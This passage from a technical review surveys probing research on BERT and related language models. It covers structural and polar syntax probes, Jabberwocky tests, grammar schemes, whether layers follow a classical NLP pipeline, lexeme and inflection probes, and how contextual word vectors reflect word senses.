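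The first term is the total distance along the correct links, and the second is the smallest total that any tree can reach. The loss is zero whenever the correct tree is the shortest one, even if the other distances are far off. Suppose $B$ put the four words on a line, with "penguins" at −1, "eat" at 0, "fish" at 1 and "small" at 2. The spanning tree would be correct, so the parser's loss would be zero. But the squared distance from "penguins" to "small" would be 9 instead of 3, and the structural probe's loss would be 1.25.

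On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe was better in all nine at ranking the distances between every pair of words. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers instead measured distance by counting steps along each method's predicted tree, which reduced the average difference in correlation to 0.0006.

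A probe of the same size can therefore recover more correct links from BERT's vectors than the structural probe does. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend counting links, because parsing researchers understand that measure well. It is the right measure for testing whether a linear map of BERT's vectors is enough to parse a sentence. But Hewitt and Manning claim that the whole space is arranged like a tree, and testing that also requires looking at the distances between unlinked words.

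Neither method distinguishes "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat" in its tree distances, because the two trees have the same shape and neither the subject nor the object has a label. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added this information with a "polar probe". It uses the length of the line between two transformed words to predict whether they are linked, and its direction to predict how. If $s$ and $s'$ are the difference vectors for two links, the extra loss is

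$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{s,s'\in\Omega}\Big(\cos(Bs,\,Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same relation}]\Big)^2$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of links in the training data. Two subject links should be parallel (a cosine of 1), while a subject link and an object link should be at right angles (a cosine of 0). Training minimises the structural probe's loss plus ten times $\mathcal{L}_A$. Averaging the transformed difference vectors for each relation then gives a typical direction for subjects, one for objects and so on. A new link receives the relation whose direction is most nearly parallel to it, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

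On English web text, the polar probe identified the correct head and relation for 70.2% of words using vectors from BERT-large, compared with 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, two decoders with about 20 times as many parameters. Much of the gap probably arises because a decoder's vector for a subject cannot reflect a verb that comes later.

With a model whose weights were random, the probe performed at about chance in telling whether two links had the same relation. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.95 for the trained models. The original vectors already reached 0.80 without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words with the same part of speech cluster together, so part of this score may reflect the linked words' parts of speech.

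### Grammar, meaning and the distance between words

A probe trained on ordinary sentences can also exploit their meaning. Anyone who knows the words "penguins", "eat" and "fish" can guess what eats what without much grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove these cues. They trained probes on normal English, then tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. "The penguin eats a fish" might become "the thwill drokes a skarn", which has the same tree.

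Every trained model did worse on the nonsense text. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline built from fixed word vectors and positions.

The structural probe's results were weaker. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlations with those of a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of the rule that links each word to the next.

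The baseline is strong partly because the probes have little to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no directions or labels, and some of these trees are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation labels from the scheme Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used would raise the number to just over a billion.

They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, since the probes may have failed because they were not trained on invented words. BERT was not trained on them either, so its vectors for them may differ from those for real words. Replacing a verb also removes more than its meaning, since it removes grammatical information such as whether the verb normally takes an object. The drop therefore shows that the usual scores depend on familiar words, but not how much of those scores comes from grammar and how much from meaning. BERT's remaining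 20-point lead is harder to explain without some sensitivity to word endings, function words and how they combine.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that a word's predictability had little effect on whether probes found its links. This is compatible with the Jabberwocky result, because an unexpected real word, unlike an invented one, still has a vector the model learned in training and a familiar part of speech.

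The distance between two words in the sentence mattered far more. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using web text and 80,000 sentences generated from templates. In sentences such as "the cat quickly and silently walks", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to attach "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". This error was somewhat less severe in BERT.

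The probe also had more trouble finding links deep in the tree, though the distance between words could matter more than depth. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" form the most deeply nested clause but are adjacent, and the probe did better on such pairs than on the outer ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so a probe may learn to favour short links even if the model represents long ones well. Their results do not show whether the probe does worse on long links for this reason or because the model represents them less well.

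Corpus-wide averages also hide large differences between grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 relations separately. Probes did very well on set phrases and the auxiliary verbs of passives, but badly on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

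In BERT-base, three quantities accounted for 74% of the variation between relations. Two were the average distance between the linked words, on a logarithmic scale, and how widely that distance varied. The third was the diversity of the words that serve as heads. To measure it, Vigneaux and colleagues modified entropy so that similar words count as partly the same:

$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_{y} Z_{x,y}\,p(y)$$

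Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's heads that are word $x$, and $Z_{x,y}$ is the similarity between the vectors of $x$ and $y$, with negative values set to zero. A relation whose heads are all near-synonyms has entropy close to zero. With the distance measures held fixed, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional bit of entropy. The broad pattern also appeared in DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but not in a RoBERTa model trained on sentences with shuffled words.

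If these models represented "subject of" in a fully general way, the variety of verbs that take subjects should matter little. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore interpret the entropy result as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. This interpretation is plausible, but the result is a correlation across 42 relations. A single linear map also has to serve all of them, so some of the limit may come from the map rather than the models.

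### Which grammar supplies the trees

Linguists disagree about the correct tree for a sentence. Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme behind most recent probes, links content words directly. In "she walked from the room", it attaches "room" to "walked" and treats "from" as a marker on "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead attaches "from" to "walked" and "room" to "from". Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020).

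Combining the distance and depth probes gives directed trees. Links can run only from a shallower word to a deeper one, the shallowest word is the root, and an algorithm picks the tree with the smallest total distance. For multilingual BERT, UD trees fitted better than SUD trees by an average of 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points with a weighted mixture of all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

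The shape of the trees explains much of this. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 links compared with 4.2 for UD, because words such as "from" add a level. Across languages, the increase in height correlated strongly with UD's advantage (0.82). But full parsers built on BERT learned the two schemes about equally well, at 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. SUD is therefore harder to fit with these distance and depth probes, but not harder to predict from BERT in general. The comparison does not show that BERT's representations follow one linguistic theory, and a claim that BERT encodes a certain percentage of syntax is incomplete without the name of the scheme.

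A model may also represent distinctions that UD leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 decoders and tested them on three kinds of question:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In UD, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the verb "eat" or "ate" in all three questions. Yet in every model, at most layers, the probe distance was longer in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and shorter in the "think" question. Chen and Chin attribute these differences to "phases", units of clause structure in Chomsky's Minimalist theory.

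A simpler explanation is that "he ate" is a more ordinary subject and verb than "him eat". To test such explanations, Chen and Chin kept the question's wording the same but replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb with that of a verb from another type of question. Their account predicts that the distance between "what" and the embedded subject and the distance between that subject and its verb will shift in opposite directions, as they did in 8 of the 13 models. This makes a purely surface explanation less likely, at least in those eight, but other theories of grammar might predict the same pattern. The study included no encoders.

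Some grammatical patterns have meanings that a dependency tree does not capture. In "the more you read, the more you know", the paired phrases mean that two things increase together. Construction grammar treats such pairings of form and meaning as basic units of language. *CxGBERT* (2020) used several probes on BERT and concluded that it had access to a good deal of information about constructions. Weissweiler and colleagues (2022) studied the "the more … the more" pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The models could distinguish the pattern from sentences that looked similar. However, they failed to apply its meaning when they had to draw a conclusion from it, so recognising a construction's form is poor evidence that a model has learned its meaning.

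### One probe for many languages

Multilingual BERT appears to use a shared subspace for the syntax of different languages, even though its training data had no translated sentence pairs. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) extended the structural probe to test for this. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), their main result was that the same linear probe could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages they studied.

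A probe that works in several languages is also stronger evidence than one trained and tested on English alone, because it cannot rely only on English words or word order. But UD was designed to make the trees of different languages look alike, which makes a shared probe easier to find. Kulmizev and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and still got very different scores, so a common subspace may not fit every language equally well.

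### Trees without labelled examples

All the probes so far learn from sentences that linguists have parsed. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoided this by using BERT's own masked-word task, with no probe to train. To measure how much "small" affects "fish" in "penguins eat small fish", they mask "fish" and record the vector at its position. Then they mask "small" as well and record the vector at the position of "fish" again. The distance between the two vectors is the effect:

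$$f(i,j) = \big\lVert\, h_i(\text{mask } i) - h_i(\text{mask } i \text{ and } j) \,\big\rVert$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector at position $i$. A large value means that word $j$ contributes a lot to what BERT represents at the gap. Computing this value for every pair of words gives a table, from which a standard algorithm can build the tree whose links have the highest total value. The trees Wu and colleagues obtained from BERT were clearly better than baselines with no linguistic information, such as linking each word to its neighbour.

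Because the method has no weights to train, it cannot memorise the answers, and researchers do not have to choose a loss function. But it does not isolate grammar. "Penguins" may strongly affect the vector for a masked "fish" because penguins eat fish, although the two words are not directly linked in the tree. The overlap with linguists' trees shows that grammatical links help determine which words affect each other in BERT, alongside meaning and familiar word combinations.

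## Whether layers follow the order of a classical language pipeline

The structural probes recovered trees best from BERT's middle layers, around layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layer 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Older language software often parsed sentences as one of several stages. One program labelled parts of speech, a second used those labels to parse the sentence, and later programs found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents these steps in about the same order, from its lower layers to its higher ones, although its designers did not build the stages in.

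### Two measures of where a task belongs

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which predicts labels for spans of text, on eight tasks. They placed each task in the layers in two ways. For the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers, as in ELMo. Training on task $\tau$ sets a weight $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$, and the weights add up to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer under those weights:

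$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

A probe that puts weight 0.2 on layer 4, 0.5 on layer 6 and 0.3 on layer 8 has a centre of gravity of 6.2. But an average can hide a lot. In BERT-large, a probe that weights the embeddings and all 24 layers equally has a centre of gravity of 12, and so does one that uses only layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights depart from equal ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

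$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\big((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is zero for equal weights and grows as the weight gathers on a few layers.

The second measure uses a series of probes. The probe $P_\tau^{(0)}$ receives only the token embeddings, $P_\tau^{(1)}$ can also use layer 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

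and the expected layer averages the layers in proportion to their gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{1\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \cdots + L\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \cdots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 from the embeddings, layer 2 raises this to 90, layer 6 raises it to 95, and no other layer helps. The expected layer is (2 × 10 + 6 × 5) / 15, or about 3.3.

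The first 80 points do not count, because both sums start at layer 1. This matters most for part of speech, where the probe got 89% of tags right at layer 0. The expected layer for part of speech therefore describes only the minority of words, such as "play", whose tag the probe could not predict from the embedding alone.

Overfitting in the probe can also distort the expected layer. Tenney and colleagues noticed that scores sometimes dropped when they added the last one or two layers to the probe's input. If adding layer 4 raises the score by 10 points and adding layer 24 lowers it by one, the expected layer is (40 − 24) / 9, or about 1.8, even though only layer 4 helped.

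### The average order

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrase types, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth in both.

Syntax was also easier to localise than meaning. The probes for syntactic tasks put most of their weight on a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relations between entities spread their weight almost evenly across layers. The harder examples of those two tasks became solvable gradually across almost the whole network. Tenney and colleagues could not tell whether BERT represents the relevant abstractions poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to localise. Many examples of named-entity labelling were solvable at layer 1, with the rest spread over later layers. The evidence that meaning comes late is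 therefore mainly from semantic roles and coreference.

The two measures give the same order but different depths. In BERT-large, most of the gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights clustered in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough for many examples, so scores rise early, while difficult examples need later layers. When the weights were highly concentrated, the heaviest ones fell on or just after the last layer that still improved the score. This would make sense if a probe with access to every layer gives the most weight to one from which it can solve both easy and hard examples. A claim such as "BERT-large parses in layer 5" therefore depends on the measure used.

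### "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs"

The order is an average over many examples, and single sentences often depart from it. Tenney and colleagues recorded what the probes predicted at each layer of BERT-base for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat" and "Toronto" is a sports team. On a poster about the study, they reported that by layer 2 or 3 the probe for semantic roles had identified "Toronto" as the thing being smoked. The probe for names first labelled "Toronto" as a place, then changed the label to an organisation between layers 3 and 7. A classical pipeline would have classified the name before assigning semantic roles.

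Tenney and colleagues interpret this as BERT using the role to correct the type of name. The timing is consistent with this, but "playoffs" and "hits" are also strong clues that "Toronto" is a team, and attention could have carried that information to "Toronto" directly. The trace shows when each answer became readable, not whether one led to the other.

Another of their sentences, "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", departs even further from the average order. Coreference comes last in that order, but the probe correctly linked "him" to "the hurt man" from the embeddings alone. These layer-0 vectors contain nothing about how the words relate in this sentence, so the prediction must have been based on the words themselves. The probe needed several layers to reject the false links between expressions that refer to different people.

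### Layer studies that disagree

Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer of BERT-base and found that tagging and chunking (dividing a sentence into simple phrases) worked best in the middle layers. This can be consistent with the claim that part of speech comes first, because the two results use different measures. They looked for the layer with the highest score, whereas the expected layer gives most weight to the layers where the score rises fastest. For example, if tagging accuracy is 89% at layer 0, 95% at layer 2 and 96.5% at layer 6, then falls slightly, the best single layer is 6 but the expected layer is about 2.8. Neither measure shows that part of speech belongs to a single layer.

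Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn About the Structure of Language?*, ran the ten sentence tasks from Conneau and colleagues on each layer of BERT. Their summary, which many later papers repeat, puts surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. But most of the semantic tasks, like the syntactic ones, got their best scores in the middle layers. This is partly because of how the tasks were labelled. Conneau and colleagues classed the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject as semantic, though a linguist could reasonably call either one grammar.

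Two BERT models tested on Dutch instead of English also roughly followed the expected order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) tested BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT on part of speech, dependencies, names and coreference. The layer weights for part of speech and dependencies barely changed between two collections of text from different genres. But the weights for multilingual BERT always peaked in an earlier layer than those for BERTje, so findings about a numbered layer in one BERT do not necessarily apply to the same layer in another, even when both have 12 layers.

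De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at part of speech. They trained 26 probes, one for each layer of each model plus the embeddings, and all 26 tagged 85% of the test words correctly. On the other 1,720 words, different parts of speech followed different paths:

- Closed classes, which rarely gain new words (pronouns, for example), improved until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed level.
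- Nouns became recognisable early, while verbs went on improving for more layers.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

How often the probes confused particular tags also changed with depth. In the upper half of the network, for example, the probes confused proper nouns with pronouns much less often but with adjectives more often. A single peak for part of speech averages over all these changes, so De Vries and colleagues recommend combining layers.

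In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the Jawahar and Tenney experiments and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation. With their own probe, GridLoc, they also took account of token positions, rounds of training and random starting points, and found stronger regularities than by looking at depth alone. They still thought that BERT's structure had a linguistic basis.

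### Easy examples and short distances

Tasks can appear to follow an order across layers because their datasets differ in difficulty. If most examples of one task contain a word that gives away the answer and most examples of another do not, the first task will seem to belong to lower layers, even if BERT handles equally hard examples of both at the same depth.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested one source of difficulty, context length. They defined it as the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the second, or as the length of the span in tasks with only one. They reproduced the findings of Tenney and colleagues, then showed that the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as they included longer examples.

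Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each example becomes solvable at a single layer, and at both lengths dependencies become solvable one layer before names.

| | Names | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that resolves short examples | 3 | 2 |
| Layer that resolves long examples | 7 | 6 |
| Share of long examples in the data | 10% | 90% |
| Expected layer | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Dependencies now seem to come more than two layers *after* names. Slobodkin and colleagues found that this reversal can occur in real data. In BERT-base, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every range of lengths, but dependencies of length nine or more had a higher expected layer than names of length three to five.

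To compare tasks fairly, they gave both tasks the same mixture of lengths. With $c$ for context length and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the tasks, the corrected difference is

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big[E_\Delta(\ell \mid c, t_2) - E_\Delta(\ell \mid c, t_1)\big]\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

NDE stands for natural direct effect, a term from causal inference. In the invented example, using the lengths of the names for both tasks gives dependencies an expected layer of 2.4, one layer below that for names. In the real comparisons, this correction increased one gap by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold, and reduced another by 0.73 layers, or 86%.

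Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by freely choosing the lengths for each task. In one of these rankings, named entities come after semantic roles. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the data still exclude about 96% of them, and at least some pairs of tasks must keep their order at any mixture of lengths. Most real datasets would also have a less lopsided mixture of lengths than those that produce the extreme rankings. The seven tasks did not include part-of-speech tagging, so the result does not test the first step of the supposed pipeline.

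It is also not obvious why distance should require more layers, since every token in BERT can attend to every other in a single layer. Longer examples probably take more layers because more words between the two spans compete as possible answers. If so, context length is a rough proxy for ambiguity, and other kinds of difficulty could also shift the order.

### What the probe can reach

The type of probe can also affect the apparent order. To decide whether "he" and "him" are different people, BERT may need information from a verb between them, and an edge probe cannot use that information until attention has moved it into the representation of one of the pronouns. A probe with access to the whole sentence might find the answer several layers earlier. Edge probing could therefore make tasks that link distant words appear in later layers, with less effect on part-of-speech tagging, which labels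 one word at a time.

The best layer can also depend on whether the probe has access to earlier ones. In the Dutch experiments, de Vries and colleagues found that adding a layer sometimes improved a probe that used all layers up to that point, even though a probe on the added layer alone did worse than one on the previous layer. The added layer had apparently made some information easier to read and other information harder.

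### Layers that add to what came before

A further difficulty is that a probe may read at one layer what an earlier layer computed, because each layer adds its result to a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. If $u^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds, and we ignore the rescaling after each addition, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u^{(k)}$$

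If layer 3 adds a component that marks a word as a noun, that component stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Later additions can also make the component easier or harder to separate from the rest of the sum, so its readability may rise and fall over many layers even if none of them is devoted to nouns.

The Dutch results are consistent with such gradual change. The probes were not given the order of the layers, yet their learned weights mostly formed smooth curves when de Vries and colleagues arranged them by depth. Cumulative scores handle the problem better than mixing weights, because a layer counts only if it improves on all the earlier ones. Even then, a gain may mean either that the layer computed something new or that it put existing information into a form the probe could use.

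A pipeline also requires later stages to rely on earlier ones. Semantic roles could become readable in later layers than syntactic dependencies even if BERT computed the two separately and roles just took more layers. To test whether one stage relies on another, researchers have to interfere with the earlier property, as they later did by erasing it from the vectors.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

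Most of this work concerns the original BERT, but Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including BERT, DeBERTaV3 and decoders of up to 8 billion parameters. They probed for a word's lexeme, which is the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" and "walked" share one), and its inflection, which is its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes on English at the bottom, middle and top layers of six models.

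| Model | Lexeme, bottom | Lexeme, middle | Lexeme, top | Inflection, bottom | Inflection, middle | Inflection, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| BERT-large | 89.6 | 73.7 | 53.1 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 84.0 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 93.9 | 97.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
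| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 |

Word identity (the lexeme) becomes harder to recover in deeper layers, most of all in the encoders, while inflection can be recovered at every layer and so does not belong to a particular stage. Much of a word's inflection is visible in its spelling, so a probe can detect it from the earliest layers, and context adds only a few points to the probe's score. The idea that surface features belong to the lower layers fits the results for lexemes but not those for inflection.

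Li and Subramani point out that predicting the lexeme is harder than predicting the inflection. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and the probes made most of their errors on rare words. The same loss of information could barely affect a choice between a few inflections but cause many errors in a choice among many lexemes. A vector can also lose information about the exact word while keeping the sense it has in that sentence, so a fading lexeme does not mean that the word's meaning fades.

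In BERT-base, selectivity for inflection rises from 0.35 in the bottom layer to 0.61 in the top layer because accuracy on the control task falls from about 59% to 34%. A probe can solve that task only by identifying the word, and words become harder to identify with depth. Accuracy on the real labels hardly changes, so the rise in selectivity does not show that higher layers represent inflection better. For lexemes, selectivity stays at or below 0.13 in BERT-base, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. However, low selectivity is expected for lexemes because naming a lexeme is itself largely a matter of recognising the word, which makes the real task and its control nearly the same.

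DeBERTaV3-large loses the most word identity. This agrees with the argument of Shtopko and colleagues that ELECTRA's training task, which DeBERTaV3 shares, does not require the last layer to retain which word was there. In BERT-base, lexeme accuracy kept falling from 56.4% at three-quarters of the depth to 50.7% at the end. This is more surprising, because De Vries and colleagues suggested that BERT's last layers turn back towards specific words, which the model must finally output, and that this would explain why grammatical information declines near the top. The result may still be compatible with their suggestion. BERT's MLM head applies a non-linear step before it scores the vocabulary, so it may recover words that a linear probe cannot, and training requires it to do so for only 15% of tokens.

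Li and Subramani also compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention heads. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 60 to 90% from the residual stream but only 20 to 40% from the attention outputs. This would be expected if a word's identity is carried forward mostly in the residual stream while attention adds context from other words. However, they averaged the outputs of all the heads in a layer, which may itself have removed some information.

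Five other languages showed the same broad pattern, with the steepest loss in Turkish, where average lexeme accuracy fell from about 95% to 25%. Turkish builds long words out of many endings, so a single lexeme has many rare forms. None of the models in those five languages was encoder-only, and the training checkpoints examined came from two decoders, OLMo-2 and Pythia. In these two decoders, inflection was easy to read from the earliest checkpoints, but lexemes became harder to read as training went on.

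### Measuring change without linguistic labels

It is also possible to study the layers without choosing any linguistic task. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed the same texts through 31 models, 13 of them encoders trained further to produce text embeddings. They pooled each text into one vector per layer and found the set of directions that accounts for most of the variation among the texts. If $d_{a,b}$ is the distance between these sets at layers $a$ and $b$, then three neighbouring layers form a triangle, and its area $A$ shows how sharply the path bends:

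$$\kappa_{\ell+1} = \frac{4A}{d_{\ell,\ell+1}\; d_{\ell+1,\ell+2}\; d_{\ell,\ell+2}}$$

When the three layers lie on a straight line, the area is zero and so is $\kappa$. On average, the sharpest bend came 56% of the way through the encoders, 89% through decoders trained for embeddings, and 78% through ordinary decoders.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each text kept the same nearest neighbours from one layer to the next. If a text has ten neighbours at each of two layers and eight are the same, the overlap is 8 out of 12 distinct neighbours, or 0.67. In decoders, this overlap was higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by 0.14 for the embedding models and 0.12 for the others. In encoders, the difference was about 0.02.

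They consider the mid-depth bend consistent with earlier evidence that encoders concentrate their processing in the middle layers. The bend suggests that encoders and decoders reorganise text at different depths, so layer findings from BERT may transfer poorly to decoders, even when layers are matched by relative depth. But they used whole texts and no grammatical labels, so the bend could come from topic or style as easily as from syntax.

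## Word meaning, word senses and context

Li and Subramani found that the exact word becomes harder to recover from BERT's vectors in higher layers. This may be partly because each layer mixes more of the surrounding sentence into a word's vector. The mixing is useful for words with several meanings, such as "bank", but makes it harder to measure what the vector represents.

### "Bank" in two sentences

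The word "bank" has different meanings in "she fished from the bank of the river" and "she opened an account at the bank", but both occurrences start with the same token embedding. Attention heads can take information from "river" in the first sentence and from "account" in the second. Each layer adds this information to the vector for "bank", so the two vectors move apart.

Researchers usually measure how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

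$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, imagine that a vector has only two coordinates, one for money and one for water, and that "bank" starts at (1, 1) in two different sentences. If "river" adds (0, 1) at each layer in one sentence and "account" adds (1, 0) in the other, the two vectors for "bank" are (1, 2) and (2, 1) after one layer and (1, 3) and (3, 1) after two. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.6. BERT's coordinates have no such labels, and its position embeddings make even the starting vectors slightly different.

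### How much a word's vector changes

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this effect in BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2, using words that appear in at least five different contexts. The self-similarity of a word $w$ at layer $\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in $n$ contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos\big(h_\ell^{(j)},\, h_\ell^{(k)}\big)$$

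Here $h_\ell^{(j)}$ is the word's vector in context $j$. A layer that ignored context would score 1. But a score of 0.95 means little if random words at the same layer have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted this average from the score.

After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, most of all in GPT-2. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, although they are not especially ambiguous. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects how much its vectors vary more than its number of meanings does, and that the models do not assign one vector to each sense. This is good evidence against fixed sense vectors, but a word's vectors could vary widely and still group by sense.

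The third measure concerns how well one static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. If the word's vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, from largest to smallest, the maximum explainable variance is

$$\mathrm{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Ethayarajh also measured the share of the variation among a word's vectors that lies along a single direction, again subtracting the value for random words, and reported that less than 5% remained, on average, in every layer of all three models. One direction therefore accounts, on average, for less than five percentage points more of the variation among a word's own vectors than among the vectors of random words. Because the figure is a difference between two shares, it does not mean that a static vector captures less than 5% of what a word's vectors contain.

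Ethayarajh also reported an average below 5% for BERT before the subtraction, which does not fit the formula. A word with five occurrences has at most five non-zero singular values, so its score must be at least 20%. If the vectors have equal lengths, the score must also be at least their average cosine similarity, which is far above 0.05 in BERT's upper layers. The notes to Ethayarajh's published code describe the unadjusted values as high.

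### Clusters of senses

Contextual vectors tend to group by sense. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, describe two earlier studies of this. Wiedemann and colleagues, in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), found that BERT places a word's senses in different regions of the vector space. Reif and colleagues used the structural probe method and found a linear map under which distances between vectors reflect relations between senses.

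A program can use such regions to work out which sense a writer intended. It averages the vectors of labelled examples for each sense, then gives a new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. If the average for river banks is (1, 3) and the average for financial banks is (3, 1), a new "bank" at (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and 0.71 with the second.

Mohebbi and colleagues found a similar separation for the word ending "##s", which WordPiece uses both for plural nouns and for verbs such as "reads". After BERT-base's first few layers, the two uses formed separate clusters, and whole words such as "men" and "works" grouped with the matching cluster. The clusters appear in t-SNE plots, which reduce 768 dimensions to two and can make groups look more distinct than they are.

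In the harder Word-in-Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, trained a small classifier that received only the cosine similarity between the word's two final-layer vectors. It was right for 67.9% of pairs with BERT-large and 61.8% with BERT-base, compared with about 50% for guessing. So a word's sense affects where its vector lies, but the distance between two vectors is an unreliable sign of whether the sense has changed. Cosine similarity itself may cause some of the errors.

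### One large coordinate

If vectors pointed in all directions equally often, the average cosine similarity between two random words would be about 0. Ethayarajh found higher averages in almost every layer of the three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the average was close to 1. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy, and the vectors seem to lie in a narrow cone.

A later study traced most of the crowding to a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each of the $d$ coordinates:

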